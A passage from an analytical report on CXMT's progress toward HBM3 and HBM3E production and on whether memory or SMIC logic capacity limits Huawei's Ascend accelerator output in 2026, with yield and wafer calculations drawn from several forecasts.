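Wang had forecast that CXMT would begin mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but it did not. In April, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES (2026) reported that CXMT's schedule had slipped and mass production was unlikely that year. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of 8-high HBM3 and was having even more trouble with 12-high. They thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, because customers would want something more competitive in 2027. MS Hwang of the research firm Counterpoint predicted in July that Chinese companies could manufacture HBM3 in the first half of 2027, according to Benzinga's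 *China Is Coming For SanDisk* (2026).

CXMT appeared to have stabilised its G4 DRAM process, but an HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die and has to meet stricter requirements, so fewer of them pass. Wang and colleagues considered stacking a bigger obstacle than making the DRAM. Wang's 2025 analysis had relied on DRAM and left out stacking, while Zakaria had treated stacking as a short-term problem.

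Stacking is hard because the dies are ground to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and crack easily. The heat of bonding can also warp a die, because silicon, metal and the filler between the dies expand by different amounts. A warped die may connect with its neighbour at some of the tiny metal bumps but not others. Solder can also run between two bumps and short them, and any gap in the filler traps heat.

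Heat remains a problem once the stack is running. The cooler sits on top, so heat from the base die has to pass through every DRAM die above it. Memory cells lose charge faster when hot, so the chip has to spend more time refreshing them.

A 12-high stack makes all of this worse. It has to be about the same height as an 8-high stack to fit under the same cooler. If the dies took up the entire height, each could be only two thirds as thick. A sheet's resistance to bending varies with the cube of its thickness, so each die would be about 30% as stiff. The taller stack also has four more bonds that can fail and four more layers for heat to cross. If one layer fails beyond repair, the manufacturer can lose the working dies stacked with it.

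Memory makers have two main ways of bonding the stack. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then press and heat them one at a time. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is faster and removes heat better but is worse at controlling warping, so SK Hynix added a temporary bonding step to hold the dies in place.

Zakaria reported that CXMT was adopting SK Hynix's method, though Wang and colleagues consider that unsettled. If the report is right, CXMT will need a suitable compound. SK Hynix spent several years developing its own with the Japanese supplier NAMICS, which sells it to no other memory maker. Even without export controls, CXMT and a different supplier would probably need years of joint work to reach high yields.

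The leaders also have trouble stacking memory dies. Wang and colleagues report cracked dies and overheating in 12-high HBM4. They expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra accelerator to use 12-high HBM4E instead of 16-high, partly because taller stacks would waste too much scarce DRAM. These problems could slow the leaders enough to help CXMT catch up, although the leaders' product is harder to make.

### G5 and the jump to HBM3E

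CXMT did better with its next DRAM process, G5, which was slightly ahead of forecast. Wang and colleagues consider G5 equivalent to 1-alpha. DIGITIMES reported in early 2025 that TechInsights expected only samples in the second half of 2026, but CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that G5 had entered mass production.

Zhang and Tao (2026) report CXMT's figures for G5 in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*. The active areas, the strips of silicon that hold the cells' transistors, have a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres. The strips therefore repeat every 23.9 nanometres, compared with the 29.8 that TechInsights measured in G4. Double patterning with a DUV scanner can reduce this spacing to only about 36 nanometres, so CXMT used quadruple patterning, as SMIC did for N+3.

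CXMT also said that G5 produces at least 50% more dies per wafer than G4, which is consistent with the measurements. The strips are 20% closer together, and if the cells shrank that much in both directions, about 55% more of them would fit in the same area. G5 includes high-k metal gates, so CXMT has solved that problem well enough to start production, as Zakaria expected.

The announcement confirms Wang's argument that CXMT could reach a 1-alpha-class node without EUV. But it gave no yield, and the two products it described were memory for phones and other portable devices. CXMT would still have to make G5 dies suitable for HBM and stack them.

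CXMT had meanwhile started on HBM3E. At the end of August, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) relayed a report that CXMT was making small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were among the companies testing the memory with their processors. The output was probably samples, because two months later a source in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) still expected limited production to start by the end of the year. According to that article, CXMT was going ahead because of an acute shortage of HBM, even though most of the chips were unusable.

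According to another of Reuters' sources, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and a second one modified to improve yield, which suggests it was still working on the design. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

By Wang's method, CXMT would be two years behind counting from limited production of HBM3E in late 2026, or three counting from the planned expansion in 2027. Two years is better than his most optimistic case, and both dates are far earlier than the 2030 to 2032 implied by his first forecast. But if CXMT's HBM3E performs like a product SK Hynix launched in 2022, customers who receive it in 2026 or 2027 will get memory that is four or five years behind. Wang's July 2026 estimate of four years is therefore more realistic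 than the two or three years based on the label "HBM3E". That month, Samsung said it had expanded sales of HBM4 and was shipping samples of HBM4E to major customers.

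## How much high-bandwidth memory can China obtain, and does it limit AI chip output?

Huawei built many of its Ascend 910Cs with HBM2E, an older generation than the HBM3 and HBM3E that CXMT has been working on. So memory four years behind can still go into Chinese accelerators, if CXMT makes enough of it.

### The June 2026 model

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is close to Micron's 385,000 and about half of Samsung's 720,000. Very little of it goes to HBM:

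| End of year | All CXMT wafers a month | Wafers a month for HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

On these figures, CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Its share of usable HBM would be smaller because its yields are lower than its rivals'.

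CXMT's filings support only the first row, since they show that little of its 2025 revenue came from HBM. Other estimates for 2026 are higher. Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) estimates that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month towards HBM3, twice the SemiAnalysis figure.

For 8-high HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the DRAM dies on a wafer pass their tests before stacking (the front-end yield) and that 70% of the assembled stacks work (the back-end yield). At these yields, only about 25% of the dies end up in a working stack.

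Reports from October 2026 are close to this estimate, though they concern HBM3E. Reuters' sources said that as little as 20% of CXMT's output was usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu puts the front-end yield at 30% and the back-end yield at 70% in *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), but names no source for the split.

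Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle, but in their own model CXMT loses far more dies before stacking begins. Both could be true if they expect the back-end yield to fall sharply for 12-high stacks. For 8-high stacks, though, CXMT has more to gain from making better DRAM dies.

### From wafers to accelerators

As an illustration, not a forecast, the following calculation estimates how many Ascend 910Cs one month of HBM production could supply, at the 30,000 wafers expected for the end of 2026.

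CXMT does not disclose how many HBM dies it gets from a wafer, so the calculation uses SK Hynix's HBM3 density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which Patel and colleagues report. At that density, a 16-gigabit die covers 100 square millimetres, and about 640 fit on a 300 mm wafer. Eight dies make a 16-gigabyte stack, and eight stacks provide the 910C's 128 gigabytes. For the last step, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on export controls, assumes that 70% of packaged accelerators work.

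| Step | At the June model's yields | At SK Hynix's yield |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers a month | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Dies before testing | 19.2 million | 19.2 million |
| Share of dies that end up in working stacks | 24.5% | 70% |
| Working 8-high stacks | 588,000 | 1.68 million |
| Packages with eight stacks each | 73,500 | 210,000 |
| Working accelerators a month | 51,000 | 147,000 |
| Working accelerators a year at this rate | 620,000 | 1.8 million |

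These totals are somewhat too high because CXMT's dies are probably larger than SK Hynix's and the calculation leaves out the silicon for base dies. The comparison between the columns is more reliable. Raising the yield to SK Hynix's level would increase output as much as nearly tripling the number of wafers, and would need far fewer new machines.

The annual totals are for a full year at 30,000 wafers a month, a rate CXMT would reach only in December 2026. Epoch AI allows five months from starting an HBM wafer to finishing an accelerator. It calculates that this delay and the gradual increase in production together cut Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Applying the same reduction to the illustration leaves about 1.8 million stacks in 2026, enough for roughly 150,000 working 910Cs.

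That is close to the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 back in September 2025. They thought this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, apparently without subtracting packaging failures. AI Frontiers was much more optimistic, with 7 million stacks for about 600,000 accelerators. (The commentary calls them "dies", but its arithmetic works only for stacks.)

### Would CXMT choose to make more?

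CXMT currently earns more from an ordinary DRAM wafer than from an HBM wafer. According to Wang and colleagues, the ordinary wafer delivers more than three times as many bits on a like-for-like basis, at a higher profit margin. CXMT's poor HBM yields could widen the gap further. An ordinary wafer delivers about six times as many usable bits if CXMT's ordinary DRAM is 1.85 times as dense as its HBM, the ratio at SK Hynix, and 85% of its ordinary dies work, compared with 25% of its HBM dies.

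The memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM even more attractive to CXMT, whose average selling price more than quadrupled over the three quarters to March 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals', so its recent profits come mainly from high prices.

So CXMT has good reason to delay HBM until its yields improve, but it can't improve them without running HBM wafers through the process.

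CXMT's share-sale prospectus lists no HBM project, which suggests that the company is putting ordinary DRAM first. The omission is weaker evidence that CXMT can't afford HBM, because its net profit in the first quarter of 2026 alone was $4.8 billion, more than it planned to spend from the sale. CXMT may also have left HBM out to avoid drawing attention to a product that American export controls target.

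Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM than prices alone would justify. The government has plenty of influence over the company, as state investors were due to hold well over 30% of it after the listing. The city of Hefei funded about 80% of the first phase of the original project and stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses. DIGITIMES wrote in October 2025 that CXMT "bears heavy policy expectations". Some of the pressure is commercial, since Alibaba, a potential customer for CXMT's HBM, owns nearly 4% of the company.

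The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 therefore depend partly on politics. The figure of 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028 could prove too high if DRAM prices stay high and Beijing is willing to wait for HBM. But CXMT has plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity to convert if Beijing insists. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once CXMT had the extra tools HBM requires.

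### Foreign memory and Huawei's own

Most of the HBM in Huawei's accelerators up to 2025 was foreign. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks, mostly before the American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and will use up the last of it in 2026.

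Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3 indirectly, and they think Chinese chip designers would choose it over CXMT's if it were available. They also expect the worldwide shortage to discourage foreign suppliers from risking a violation, since they can easily sell their HBM elsewhere. Estimates of how much reaches China are very uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its own "highly speculative".

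Huawei says it has its own HBM. According to Downing, Huawei was shipping this memory in late November 2026 without saying who made it. The maker could be XMC, the Wuhan company in Huawei's separate supply chain, though XMC was still working at research scale in August 2025. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Alternatively, CXMT could be making the memory to Huawei's design, since Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to have a custom HBM that is faster than the industry standard. In that case, counting Huawei's HBM separately from CXMT's output would overstate China's supply.

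Epoch AI combines these sources in its estimate of Huawei's production for 2026:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025. It matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans but is well above Bloomberg's earlier figures. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays those figures as about 600,000 910Cs and at most 1.6 million Ascend dies, which would make no more than 800,000 accelerators at two dies each.

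The estimate of 240,000 accelerators with domestic HBM looks doubtful. Each 950DT takes four stacks, so Huawei would need almost a million working stacks. But with five weeks of the year left, Downing reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei could come closer to the estimate if its unnamed supplier is Chinese and producing more than outsiders realise.

The 950PR shows that Huawei can sell accelerators without any HBM. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so Huawei aims it at processing prompts rather than generating answers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues judged such memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. They also predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, the prediction holds for accelerators with HBM but doesn't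 account for the 750,000 that Huawei designed to work without it.

### Memory or logic?

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that HBM was already the tighter limit. They estimated that SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends in total because it lacked memory. For 2026, they thought China could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough HBM for all its advanced logic capacity, instead of about 300,000. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This may suggest that Beijing also sees HBM as the tighter limit, though governments also tend to ask for what they think they can get.

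Wang did not sign that report. The June 2026 report, which he did sign, also warns of a severe HBM shortage in China.

Epoch AI also calls HBM the main bottleneck, but its projections use SemiAnalysis's wafer figures for CXMT and assume that HBM remains the limit through 2028, so they are not independent evidence. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures would be upper bounds if logic dies or packaging ran out first.

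In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity was a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than design capability. This doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues, because the HBM shortage could still be a more pressing constraint than either. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* lists both HBM and factory capacity as bottlenecks.

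Whether SMIC is the tighter limit depends largely on how much advanced chipmaking capacity China has, and estimates differ widely. Nikkei's sources put China's output of advanced chips below 20,000 wafers in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC alone to have capacity for 45,000 a month by then. Different definitions of "advanced", or the difference between output and capacity, may explain some of the gap.

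Even the lower figure could be enough for Huawei's plans, depending on yield. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres. If 45% of the dies work, which is the yield at the invented defect rate used earlier, SMIC needs about 2,800 wafers a month. If only 10% work, it needs about 12,500, well over half of Nikkei's figure, and phone chips and other AI companies need wafers too. Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes these dies on its N+3 process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 will have low yields on large AI chips and will not be viable for making them.

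The evidence suggests that memory will limit Huawei's AI chip output more than logic dies in 2026. If Huawei is putting slower memory in half of its accelerators, it has more logic dies than it can find HBM for. Other Chinese companies may instead be short of logic dies, because they compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that start-ups such as MetaX were linking several smaller chips made with older technology.

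SMIC could also become the limit on AI chip output as CXMT improves. In the earlier illustration, 30,000 HBM wafers a month provide enough memory for 73,500 packages at the June model's yields. At two large dies per 910C, SMIC would have to supply 147,000 dies, or about 7,000 wafers with 21 good dies each. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, the same number of HBM wafers would provide enough memory to require about 20,000 logic wafers a month. That is more than the 18,000 a month that Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to process for AI chips by 2027. Smaller dies like the 950's or better logic yields would reduce the number of logic wafers needed.

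More memory would not be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing performance per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. With domestic HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in computing performance, or 3% in memory bandwidth. If Huawei tried to close the gap by adding more logic to each accelerator, it would need more wafers from SMIC.

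Inventories would show most directly whether HBM or SMIC's logic production is the limit. If HBM is the limit, finished logic dies should be piling up at Huawei or its packaging firms, as Patel and colleagues expected in 2025. If SMIC is the limit, CXMT should have working stacks that it cannot sell to accelerator makers. Neither Huawei nor CXMT publishes such figures, so outsiders rely on indirect signs. A teardown of the 950DT could identify who made its memory, and SMIC's yield on the 950's dies would show how many wafers Huawei needs. If CXMT's HBM output grows in 2027 and Huawei switches production from the 950PR to accelerators with HBM without making more accelerators in total, then memory was limiting their quality, and something else, probably logic or packaging, was limiting their number.
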